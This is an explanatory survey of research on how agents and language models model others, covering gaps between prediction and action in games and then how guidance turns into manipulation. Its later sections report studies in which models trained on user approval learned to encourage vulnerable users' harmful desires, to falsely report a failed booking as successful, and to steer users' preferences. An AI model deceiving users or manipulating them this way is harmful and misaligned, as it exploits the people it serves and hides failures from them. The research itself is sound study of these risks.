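In games where both sides can gain, agents need other ways to limit their risk. *Safely Using Predictions in General-Sum Normal Form Games* (Damer and Gini) describes an agent that sets a safety margin and weighs it against its confidence in the prediction. *Balancing Adaptability and Non-exploitability in Repeated Games* (DiGiovanni and Tewari, 2021) presents an agent that adapts to several classes of opponent but switches policies if it detects signs of exploitation. The new policy enforces a fair division of the rewards, so opponents have no incentive to exploit the agent.

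An agent may also notice that its model is wrong without knowing what the right model is. *ℵ-IPOMDP* (2024) gives the example of a parasite that looks like an ant and enters a colony to steal food. The guards can't work out its plan, but they can see that it eats when an ant would be working. The paper's agent similarly compares an opponent's behaviour with what its model predicts, and takes defensive action if the two differ too much. This helps against deceivers that reason at a higher level than the agent can model, as long as the deception shows in their behaviour.

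In a fully cooperative game, an agent may have no safe policy to fall back on. One of Carroll and colleagues' kitchens is divided so that neither cook can serve a soup alone, so no policy guarantees either of them a point. The agent can prepare by training with varied partners, or sometimes test its plan before relying on it, as Student-Aware Teaching did with its admission test.

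## Why can an agent predict well and still act badly?

An agent with an accurate model of another agent can still make worse decisions than an agent with an inaccurate one. In a game of hide-and-seek with two hiding places, suppose the hider will choose the left one with a probability of 55 percent. A seeker that forecasts 95 percent has a squared error of 0.16, but it looks on the left, which is the better choice. A seeker that forecasts 48 percent has a squared error of only 0.005, but it looks on the right and so finds the hider less often.

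An error in a forecast matters only if it changes the decision. An agent can forecast well and still act badly because it ignores the forecast when choosing an action. Other agents earn a high reward from a habit that involves no forecasting. Suppose two players play hide-and-seek with two hiding places, left and right, and one of them repeats any move that won the last round and switches after a loss. An opponent that alternates between left and right will beat this player in every round after the first, whether the opponent is hiding or seeking.

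### Literal and functional theory of mind

In *Position*, Riemer and colleagues measure prediction and use separately. For literal theory of mind, their experiments count how often an agent predicts its partner's next action correctly. For functional theory of mind, they calculate the agent's regret:

Σₜ (r*ₜ − rₜ)

Here rₜ is the agent's reward in round t, and r*ₜ is what the best policy against the same partner would have earned. Another measure is the regret the agent would have had if it had always given the best response to its own predictions.

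In one experiment, language models played 100 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against a partner that made the same move every time. A win was worth 1 point and a loss −1, so choosing at random gives a regret of 1 per round. The first row of the table shows a simple program that records past moves and rewards.

| Player | Moves predicted correctly | Regret per round if it had followed its predictions | Actual regret per round |
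|---|---|---|---|
| Simple program | 97.4% | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Llama 2 70B | 96.8% | 0.05 | 0.97 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 96.7% | 0.05 | 0.54 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled, 32B) | 63.7% | 0.54 | 0.07 |

Llama 2 predicted nearly every move but chose its own almost at random. The DeepSeek model, which reasons at length before answering, played better than it could have by relying on its predictions. It did much worse in the repeated prisoner's dilemma against a tit-for-tat partner, where its regret was 4.8 per round, compared with 0.25 for the simple program.

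A further test removed the need for prediction by telling Llama 3 70B what its partner was about to do. The model's regret in rock-paper-scissors was still 0.24, or 0.15 when the prompt also stressed that it should maximise its reward. The simple program did better than the model without this information.

Riemer and colleagues conclude that most theory of mind benchmarks for language models are "broken" because they measure only prediction. ToMnet's false-belief test also measures only prediction, since ToMnet never had to act. People who can predict what someone will do usually take that prediction into account when they act, but a language model may choose a move that is inconsistent with what it says about its partner.

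Part of the gap may come from how the researchers asked for predictions. Mixtral's predictions were 97 percent accurate when it only had to continue a record of the game. Accuracy fell to 60 percent when it had to answer a question about the next move, and to 34 percent, about what guessing would achieve, when it had to reason first. The high score may therefore reflect skill at continuing repetitive text.

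Random play is the equilibrium strategy in rock-paper-scissors, so some game theorists would call it the right choice. Riemer and colleagues accept this for systems made up only of well-designed AI agents, but point out that language models mostly deal with people and imperfect programs. Critics can also argue that prediction is enough when a person makes the final decision, as when a manager asks how a competitor will respond to a price cut. That is a fair objection to the word "broken", but it doesn't help someone decide whether to let the model set the price. Training a model on these games would probably close the gap between how well it predicts and how well it acts. The paper concedes this, but most services don't retrain their models for each user.

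Other researchers use the terms differently. *DialToM* (Yadav, Achananuparp and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on real counselling and persuasion conversations. Most identified a speaker's mental state correctly at least 80 percent of the time. But when they had to pick the right continuation from four options, given only a description of the mental state, most scored near or below the 25 percent expected from guessing. Gemini 3 Pro scored about 83 percent. The paper calls this second task functional, although the model still only makes a prediction and never acts on it.

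### What the model knows when it chooses

In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) looked inside newer open models, Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and GPT-OSS-20B, for a gap between prediction and action. The models played repeated games with two moves against an opponent that chose between them with fixed probabilities. The researchers estimated these probabilities from each model's internal activations as it chose its move, using a linear probe, a simple formula trained to read one quantity from a network. The best response to this estimate would have earned more than the model's own play in about 95 percent of games. Llama 3.1 closed only about a third of the gap between random and optimal play.

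A similar formula applied to the list of past moves did nearly as well as the probe, so the probe had not uncovered any deep insight into the opponent. The models were failing to use what amounts to a count of those moves. They also had to reply with a single letter, without reasoning first, which may have made the problem worse.

*Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (Chaipat, Das and Dube, 2026) studied a smaller, distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before it acts. The model played 50 games of the repeated prisoner's dilemma against each of five fixed strategies. After each sentence of its reasoning, the researchers measured its belief about the opponent's strategy and which move it was leaning toward. The belief usually settled before the decision, as one would expect if the model was using the belief to decide.

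Yet the model could play well without identifying its opponent. When the opponent moved at random, the model identified it only 26 percent of the time but chose the best move with an average probability of 87 percent. Defecting is the best response to random play, and the model tended to defect when it was unsure. The same tendency hurt it against tit-for-tat. After several rounds of mutual defection, it increasingly mistook tit-for-tat for a player that always defects, and went on defecting. In 95 percent of the rounds where it misidentified tit-for-tat, the model had identified the strategy correctly earlier in its reasoning.

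### Hide-and-seek with known beliefs

An opponent with a fixed strategy has no beliefs about the model, so these games could not test whether the model tracks its opponent's beliefs. In *Beyond Successful Play*, Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026) therefore had language models play hide-and-seek against programs whose beliefs are known exactly. The seeker gains 1 point when both players choose the same place and loses 1 when they don't, and the hider's points are the reverse. A match has 50 rounds, so scores run from −50 to 50, and a player who chooses at random averages zero against any opponent.

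The level-0 opponent learns how often the model picks each place. The level-1 opponent models a level-0 learner, and the level-2 opponent allows for learners at both lower levels. The other three opponents follow simpler rules, such as switching after a loss. In every round against a learning opponent, the simulator gives probabilities for what the opponent expects the model to do and for what the opponent will do. Xie and colleagues could therefore score the model's payoff, its forecasts and its reports of the opponent's beliefs separately. They measured payoff in live matches and tested predictions on recorded ones, where a model's answers can't change what happens next.

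Payoff alone was misleading. In one of the two roles, Qwen2.5-72B scored 48 in each of the 20 matches against the opponent that switches after a loss. A player that alternates from the start and loses only the first round gets the same score. Against the level-2 learner, Qwen2.5-72B averaged −13.0 as seeker and −16.1 as hider, worse than a version with 3 billion parameters.

The researchers then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on 9,600 decisions, each labelled with the move that would have won. Against the level-2 learner, the model's average payoff rose from −13.5 to +2.3 points as seeker and from −14.4 to −1.2 as hider. Random choice earns zero, so the model may mainly have become harder to exploit. As a hider against GPT-5.4, it still scored −14.7.

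A second version learned to name the opponent's strategy and next move before choosing its own, and it also earned more in both roles. On six recorded matches, however, its predictions were less accurate than a constant guess of 50 percent. The mean squared error of its belief reports was 0.016, compared with 0.011 for the constant guess. For the opponent's actions, its error was 0.131, compared with 0.052. The constant guess is hard to beat on beliefs because the opponents' beliefs typically differed from 50 percent by only about ten points, but the model's predictions of actions were clearly poor.

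Training directly on the opponent's action probabilities worked much better, as long as the model also received a description of the opponent's type and settings. The error fell from 0.081 to 0.010, compared with 0.059 for a constant guess. On a new set of matches, removing the description raised the error from 0.012 to 0.052. Further training that left out the description half the time made the error without it about a third lower than the same amount of training that always included it. Forecasts improved for the level-1 and level-2 opponents but got worse for the level-0 opponent.

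GPT-5.4 also had trouble inferring beliefs from the history, and its reports were again less accurate than a constant guess. But it usually acted well when given the true belief. In 54 decisions from six recorded matches, it chose the best action 66.7 percent of the time using its own estimate of the opponent's belief, and 96.3 percent when Xie and colleagues supplied the true one. Choosing an action from a belief is easy here, because a hider that expects the seeker to look left will probably hide on the right. So GPT-5.4's main weakness was making the forecast, whereas Llama 2's was using it. OpenAI has since released stronger models, including GPT-6.2 Astra, which may be better at both.

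### Opponents that are not worth modelling

An agent may predict well and use the prediction well, yet gain little reward from it. *When Does Opponent Modeling Pay Off?* (Petran and Edelkamp, 2027) studies two agents that compete for food on an 11-by-11 grid. Each sees only the squares within a distance of 2 or 5, and can't see through walls. One network uses the opponent's movements to produce a heatmap of where the opponent is probably going. A second network uses this heatmap and the agent's own observations to choose the agent's moves. The control agent has no heatmap but is otherwise the same.

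The table shows how much more food the agent with the heatmap collected per game on a map with seven scattered pieces. The figures come from the training version that worked reliably for both agents.

| Opponent | Agents see 2 squares | Agents see 5 squares |
|---|---|---|
| Forager used in training | +0.64 | +0.41 |
| Forager new to the agent | +0.31 | +0.52 |
| Tracker | +0.12 | +0.02 |

The tracker sees the whole map and heads for food that is near the agent and that the tracker can reach first. Its destination depends on the agent's own position, which the agent already knows, so the agent learns almost nothing new from the heatmap. Modelling also helped little on a map with five pieces of food close together. An agent that lost one piece could easily get another, and both agents collected about as much as they could. With only three training runs per setting, the smaller differences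 are uncertain.

The experiment also showed how a policy can come to ignore a model. When both networks started learning at the same time, the early heatmaps were mostly noise, so the second network learned to ignore them and rarely recovered after they improved. Petran and Edelkamp solved this by training the heatmap network first.

### Predicting the effect of one's own move

A guide needs to know how another agent would respond to each thing the guide might do. Recorded data can be misleading about this. Jiang and Wang (2026), in *The Social World Model Evaluation Gap*, give the example of a negotiation assistant that learns from old conversations that concessions tend to come before agreement. People may concede mainly when they already expect a deal, in which case a concession at another moment might achieve nothing. The recordings show

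P(Y | h, a)

but the assistant needs

P(Y | h, do(a))

where h is the conversation so far, a is the next move and Y is the other person's response. The term do(a) means that the assistant itself sets the move, whatever people would normally have done at that point.

Testing such a forecast on people requires the system or experimenter to choose an action, a real person to respond, and researchers to compare the response with the forecast made for that action. Jiang and Wang reviewed 113 works from 1999 to 2026 and could classify the main evaluation of 106. Forty measured success at a task, 32 measured how well a system predicted what followed actions in recorded data, and 25 measured how well it inferred someone's current state. The other nine measured how people responded to an action that the system or experimenter had chosen, and only two of these properly scored a forecast of the response.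 One studied an educational game that picked its next tutoring step at random, and the other studied how much people trusted a robot after watching it succeed or fail.

None of the 25 works on language models included such a test, and neither did the main evaluation in Carroll and colleagues' work on Overcooked. Their model of human players predicted moves from the state of the game alone, so its accuracy doesn't show whether it could predict how people would react to a particular move by the agent.

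The review may have missed some tests. One author, who knew the hypothesis, classified the whole collection, and a second author checked only the decisive cases. Both qualifying studies came from a later search specifically for such studies.

Jiang and Wang propose an experiment in which a coin toss decides, at one point in a negotiation, whether the assistant makes a concession or repeats its offer with a justification. Before the toss, three predictors estimate the chance that the person will accept. One uses only the conversation, one uses only the move, and one uses both. If the third is more accurate than each of the others, it has learned something about how this move works in this conversation. The assistant could still make worse decisions with that predictor. In the study of the educational game, better prediction of new data was associated with a lower reward for the chosen policy.

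### Testing whether an agent uses its model

The simplest check is whether an agent's action is a best response to its own stated prediction. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026) scores consistency this way. Some agreement is due to chance. *Instrumenting Failure* (2026) reports that a random move is a best response half the time in Kuhn poker but only 12 percent of the time in the bluffing game Liar's Dice. In situations where the models' actions depended on the state of the game, agreement was 19 percentage points above chance for a Qwen model and 17 for a Mistral model, but slightly below chance for OLMo.

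An agent can act consistently with its predictions even when those predictions are bad. After one kind of reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-7B chose moves in hide-and-seek that followed from its stated predictions more than 99 percent of the time, but the predictions were worse than a constant guess and it lost points on average.

A stated belief may also leave out information the model has. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model's decision helps predict the truth once its stated belief is known. If it does, the decision must reflect information that the stated belief lacks. In medical diagnosis tasks, the decisions did contain extra information, but only a little for the strongest models. These tasks had no opponent, so the gap could be larger in games.

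Stronger evidence comes from changing the agent's model of the other player and watching what the agent does. Giving the agent a correct prediction, as in the tests on Llama 3 and GPT-5.4, helps locate the problem. If the agent still plays badly, it has trouble using predictions, but if it now plays well, its own predictions were at fault.

Removing the model shows whether the agent depends on it. Petran and Edelkamp blanked out the heatmap after training. Against the familiar forager, with vision limited to 2 squares, the agent's average fell from 3.33 pieces of food to 2.23, below the control agent's average of about 2.7. Against the tracker, with the same limited vision but a less stable training method, blanking the heatmap made no difference, and the agent still collected about half a piece more than the control. In that case the heatmap had helped the agent learn but was no longer needed.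 But blanking can exaggerate an agent's dependence, because the network was never trained on an empty heatmap and may perform badly when given one.

A false but plausible model avoids much of this problem. Xie and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 beliefs taken from other matches, and it chose clearly worse actions than with the true ones. A version of Qwen2.5-7B trained by reinforcement learning changed its action in about 10 percent of decisions when given false beliefs instead of true ones, but the true beliefs did not clearly improve its forecasts. Sobotka and colleagues falsified beliefs inside the network by pushing its activations towards a different opponent strategy. In the repeated games, this moved the model's choices in the expected direction in about 70 percent of trials, compared with 50 percent expected by chance.

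The same methods could test language models whose teaching fits a Bayesian formula, by giving them a false account of what the learner knows. The most important thing to mislead a guide about is how the learner will change. Suppose a guide is playing tit-for-tat and receives convincing but false evidence that its partner will always cooperate and has stopped learning. The guide should start to defect if it was cooperating only to influence what its partner learns, but it will keep playing tit-for-tat if that is just a habit.

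## When does guiding another agent become manipulation?

A designer can change the reward, R, in the guide's formula without changing anything else. The same model predicts how a learner will respond to both lessons and tricks.

Suppose an online tutoring company can help a student in three ways, and uses a model of the student to predict the result of each. A long course would teach the most but lose the company money. A short course would teach nearly as much and make a small profit. Supplying answers on request would teach almost nothing, but the student would come back every week.

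| Way of helping | Student's gain | Company's gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long course | 10 | −4 | 6 |
| Short course | 8 | 1 | 9 |
| Answers on request | 1 | 5 | 6 |

Given the same predictions, a guide makes a different choice under each of three common objectives. Here Lₜ is the learner's reward at step t and Gₜ is the guide's.

| Objective | What the guide maximises | Best action |
|---|---|---|
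| The learner's reward | E[ Σₜ γᵗ Lₜ ] | Long course |
| The joint reward | E[ Σₜ γᵗ (Gₜ + Lₜ) ] | Short course |
| The guide's own reward | E[ Σₜ γᵗ Gₜ ] | Answers on request |

The joint objective also depends on how the designer weighs one side's gains against the other's. If the company's gains count three times as much, the totals become −2, 11 and 16, and supplying answers scores highest under this objective too.

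*Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* (Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan, 2020) compared two objectives for a program playing an investment game with people. In each of ten rounds, a person received 20 units and could invest some of them with the program. The experimenters tripled the investment, and the program decided how much of the tripled sum to repay. Dezfouli and colleagues first recorded 232 people playing with a program that repaid random amounts, and trained a neural network to predict what people would invest. Using this network as a simulated investor, they then trained two new programs, one to maximise its own earnings and the other to minimise the difference between its total earnings and the investor's.

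With new players, the selfish program earned more than the fair one, and the fair one left a smaller gap between its earnings and the player's. The selfish program repaid generously at first, then cut its repayments sharply and paid nothing in the last round. The fair program also began generously when a person invested little, so a cautious investor could not easily have told the two apart at the start. Fairness is a different objective from joint reward, because 20 units each and 30 units each are equally fair, but both players would prefer 30.

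### Is a good outcome enough?

In *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024), Li and Yin used one model of human decisions both to mislead people and to help them. In one of four tasks, participants judged whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. They saw an AI system's recommendation and an explanation that scored how much each fact, such as age or occupation, had contributed to it. Li and Yin trained a network to predict participants' decisions from this information. They then replaced the explanations with random scores and adjusted the scores until the network predicted the decision they wanted. The combined scores still had to support the AI system's recommendation, but they no longer described how the system had reached it.

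False explanations designed to bias people, for example against women in the income task, made decisions significantly less fair on at least one measure in three of the four tasks. Those designed to make people more accurate raised accuracy in three of the four. Participants rated both kinds about as transparent and useful as real explanations.

Whether the helpful version counts as manipulation depends on the definition. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) distinguishes manipulation from rational persuasion, which gives people relevant facts and sound reasons and leaves them free to weigh these. Manipulation bypasses or weakens a person's reasoning, for example by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting information. On this view, manipulation always does "process harm", and it also does "outcome harm" if the person ends up worse off. Li and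 Yin's helpful explanations would therefore still be manipulative. The European Union's AI Act is narrower, prohibiting subliminal techniques and the exploitation of vulnerabilities only where they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm.

A guide's objective therefore doesn't determine whether its guidance is manipulative. A well-meaning adviser can lie, and a selfish seller can persuade honestly by pointing out a product's real advantages.

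### Influence that nobody asked for

LILI learned to steer its partners although its objective had no term for influence. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) shows why this can happen, using the example of a recommender system and a user called Bob. Bob dislikes conspiracy theories, so he rates the first one he sees at −100. But seeing it makes him a believer, and he rates each later one at +100. His ratings therefore total −100 after one step, 0 after two and +100 after three. If leaving him alone scores 0, a system that maximises his total rating over three or more steps will convert him.

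They also prove a general result for simple settings in which a person can change once and never change back. If the average reward after the change is higher than the best the system could get without it, every optimal policy will cause the change, provided the system plans far enough ahead. This can happen without anyone telling the system to persuade the person, as long as its reward depends on the person's future behaviour and it can affect that behaviour.

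The same thing can happen when an agent learns only from recordings of people. Hong, Levine and Dragan (2023), in *Learning to Influence Human Behavior with Offline Reinforcement Learning*, recorded pairs of people playing Overcooked. For their first experiment, they collected 20 ordinary games and five in which one player also had a secret task of moving ingredients to the counters. The agent then had to earn a new bonus, either for soups its human partner delivered or for soups made only of tomatoes. It could not practise, and nobody in the recordings had deliberately influenced a partner in the way the new tasks required.

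Ten people then played with the agent. In one game it put a plate down beside its partner, who dropped an onion and went to serve the soup. Players in the recordings had sometimes left plates on counters and sometimes picked up nearby plates, and the agent had combined these behaviors. It scored higher than agents that imitated the recordings and an agent trained with a population of simulated partners.

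In a second experiment, the agent also inferred its partner's latent strategy. It blocked the way to the onions until the person went for tomatoes, then returned to its own work. With a scripted partner that always took onions, it did no better than the other methods, so its advantage with people came from changing what they did. This was one game with ten people, and all of the agent's influence was aimed at a reward the researchers had chosen. Hong and colleagues call this influence a "double-edged sword", because an agent with the wrong objective would make people worse at what they want to do.

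### Training on users' approval

Companies can also train language models on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that users give for free. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) simulated this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, using Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that had already undergone safety training. Other language models played the users and rated its replies. After each batch of conversations, training made approved replies more likely and disapproved ones less likely.

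In one setting, users told a chatbot therapist about a harmful desire, such as taking drugs. Some users approved when the chatbot encouraged them, while the rest approved of sound advice. Each conversation came with background about the user, which might suggest they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Even when only 2 percent of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage those users and advise everyone else properly. The result also held when the background did not describe the susceptible users as gullible.

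The model learned to tell vulnerable users from others because this earned the most approval. Nobody had given it a list of vulnerable users or a theory of what made them vulnerable. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference between this model and the original, probably because it behaved badly only with users who showed signs of vulnerability.

In another setting, the chatbot tried to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed. Users couldn't see the error and tended to give poor ratings when the chatbot mentioned it, so the chatbot learned to say that the booking had succeeded. Williams and colleagues then used GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations from the training data. The chatbot stopped lying about bookings but learned to talk users out of travelling, for instance by questioning whether they wanted to go in such bad weather. In the therapy setting, adding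 ordinary safety data did little to reduce harmful behaviour, even when it made up three quarters of the training data.

The same problems appeared in Google's Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters. The experiments show that users' approval can reward this behavior. We can't infer from them how often current assistants do it, because the users were simulated and all these models are small and old by the standards of late 2026.

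### What trained models do to people's judgement

Studies with real people have found a milder problem, sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement or flattery. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared advice from 11 language models with advice from people. The models endorsed users' actions 49 percent more often than people did. In 2,000 disputes where members of an online forum had judged the user to be in the wrong, the models sided with the user 51 percent of the time.

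In one of three experiments by Cheng and colleagues, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a more critical model. After eight exchanges, those who used the sycophantic model considered themselves 25 percent more in the right than those who used the critical one, and were 10 percent less willing to repair the relationship. They also trusted their model more, were more inclined to use it again, and rated its replies as better, by 9 percent according to the study's 2025 preprint. Training on such ratings would therefore favour the replies that distorted people's judgement. But the researchers measured people's intentions straight after the conversation, not whether they later apologised.

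Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested deliberate manipulation by the company's Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in the United States, Britain and India. The model had a hidden goal of winning the person over to one side of a question about public policy, finance or health. The researchers told some versions to use manipulative tactics, and gave others only the goal and an instruction not to deceive. A comparison group read equally one-sided information cards. The model could change both beliefs and behaviour, but the results varied by topic and country. How often it used manipulative tactics did not consistently predict how much it influenced people, so developers can't measure that influence just by counting tactics in transcripts.

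Developers can also train models to persuade. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) describes a method in which a model writes several replies and a second model judges which is most persuasive. The procedure is the same as testing drafts on a simulated listener, but the goal is different.

### When guidance changes the preferences that judge it

A system judged by a person's satisfaction can raise it either by finding what the person likes or by changing what they like. Teaching maths is different because a lesson doesn't change which answers on a test are right. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) simulated users who chose more predictably when they had certain tastes, which made those tastes easier to serve. A recommender trained to maximise long-term engagement pushed users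 strongly towards one such taste.

It may be unclear which of a person's preferences the system should serve. In an example from Carroll and colleagues' 2024 paper, Alice asks her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food, but later asks it to order fast food. In Bob's case, what the system does depends on which of his preferences it serves.

| Whose preferences count | What the system does |
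|---|---|
| Bob's at each moment | Converts him, if it plans at least three steps ahead |
| Bob's at the end | Converts him, even if it plans only one step ahead |
| Bob's at the start | Leaves him alone, but would keep him a believer if he already was one |
| Those of every possible Bob, none of whom may do worse than without the system | Leaves him alone |

Serving a person's original preferences can also leave them unhappy. In another example, Derek wants to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. A system that serves his original wish pushes him into that life and keeps him there. The paper compares eight objectives and finds that each either allows undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical.

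### Rewarding success without the guide

A tutoring company that earned money only from students' later exam results would have little reason to supply answers. How well this safeguard works depends on the later test. EDUARDO tested students on new problems, but this did not by itself stop the tutor from giving away solutions, because the simulated students learned just as well by copying.

A delayed rating would also expose the false ticket booking, since the user would find out at the airport. It would be less likely to expose a chatbot that had talked someone out of a good trip. In Bob's case there is no exam, so the only measure is his own opinion, which the system has changed.

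### Penalising changes in preferences

Carroll and colleagues' 2022 recommender had a penalty for moving users away from preferences that the researchers considered safe. For each set of recommendations, they calculated three scores:

r(uₜ) + r(u₀) + r(uₜ*)

The function r gives the engagement that the chosen items would produce under a set of preferences. The user's current preferences are uₜ, and their original ones are u₀. The preferences they would have developed with random recommendations are uₜ*, a proxy for how their preferences would have changed without the system.

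| Recommender | Current preferences | Original preferences | Preferences after random recommendations | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looks one step ahead | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Maximises long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Long-term, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Without the penalty, the long-term recommender had the highest engagement, but the users' original selves would have found its choices worthless. The penalty corrected this but reduced engagement by 30 percent. The third system's high total is unsurprising, since the researchers trained it to maximise that total. More usefully, the penalty still worked when they trained the system on a model of users learned from past choices, as a real company would have to. The total was then 15.52 with the penalty and 3.36 without it.

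The researchers designed the simulation to reward manipulation, and the method hasn't yet been tested on real users. The method also can't distinguish harmful changes in preferences from welcome ones. For example, someone who comes to love opera through good recommendations has moved away from their original preferences, just as Bob has.

### Looking less far ahead

If the recommender optimizes only for its next step, it has no incentive to convert Bob. But some influence benefits the system immediately. Clickbait, for example, raises engagement today but reduces the user's trust later, so a longer horizon would help here. According to Carroll and colleagues (2024), this was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons.

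In the recommender simulation, the system that looked one step ahead still changed users' preferences, though less than the system that planned for the long term. Williams and colleagues' chatbots learned to lie and manipulate in conversations of only one or two steps. A short horizon also rules out much good teaching, such as letting a student struggle with a problem now so they do better next month.

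### Disclosure and audits

Cheng and colleagues tested disclosure with 801 people. They told some that a piece of advice came from a person and others that the same text came from an AI system. The label did not significantly change how much sycophancy affected people's sense of being right or their willingness to make amends. But it gave only the source of the advice, not the fact that the adviser was flattering them or what its developers had trained it to maximise.

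An outside auditor can also miss the influence. In another experiment by Dezfouli and colleagues, people repeatedly chose between two squares, and a program decided in advance which choice would earn a reward. The program had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square, so counting the rewards would not have revealed any bias. Yet people chose the square it was steering them toward 70 percent of the time, because it tended to assign the other square's rewards to turns when they were unlikely to choose that square. *Attractor Inversion* (George, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) proposes an audit for this kind of steering that models the person with a network of only four internal units, so that an auditor can see how a schedule of rewards affects that person's choices.

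### Limiting what the guide may model

A system that knows nothing about individuals can't single out the vulnerable ones. Williams and colleagues point out that feedback from paid raters is safer than feedback from users in this respect, because a model usually has no information about which rater will judge it. Removing one sensitive detail from what the model is told about a user is a weaker protection, since their chatbot could still pick out susceptible users when nothing described them as gullible.

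Even a guide with no information about individuals can exploit weaknesses that most people share. In a third experiment by Dezfouli and colleagues, people had to press a key when they saw a common symbol and not press it when they saw a rare one. A program that received no information about their responses chose when the rare symbol appeared. People made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 when the order was random.

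It is also unclear how much more persuasive a model becomes when it knows its audience. Akbulut and colleagues cite one study in which messages tailored to people's psychological profiles were significantly more persuasive, and another in which personalisation had only small effects and the number of facts in a reply mattered more. If the second is right, models would keep most of their persuasive power under limits on personal data. Such limits would also make the preference penalty harder to apply, because it requires a model of how each user's tastes change.

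### The case for influence

Critics of such limits can point out that all teaching changes people, and that educational assistants and therapy chatbots exist to do so. Refusing to model a learner can also harm it. In the gridworld experiments, short-sighted learners did far worse when the teacher gave everyone the same demonstration. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues that language models should model individuals too. It concedes that a system with such knowledge could gradually shift people's preferences to suit its own objective while appearing to serve them, which the paper calls "preference laundering".

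This is a good argument against banning models of learners, but it doesn't justify every use of them. Someone who signs up for an algebra course has asked to be changed, knows what the teacher is trying to do and can check the results, none of which is true of Bob. The difficult cases involve people who would refuse the influence beforehand but be grateful for it afterwards, such as a smoker whom an assistant nags into quitting. Their later gratitude doesn't show that the assistant was right, because Bob is also grateful once he has been converted.
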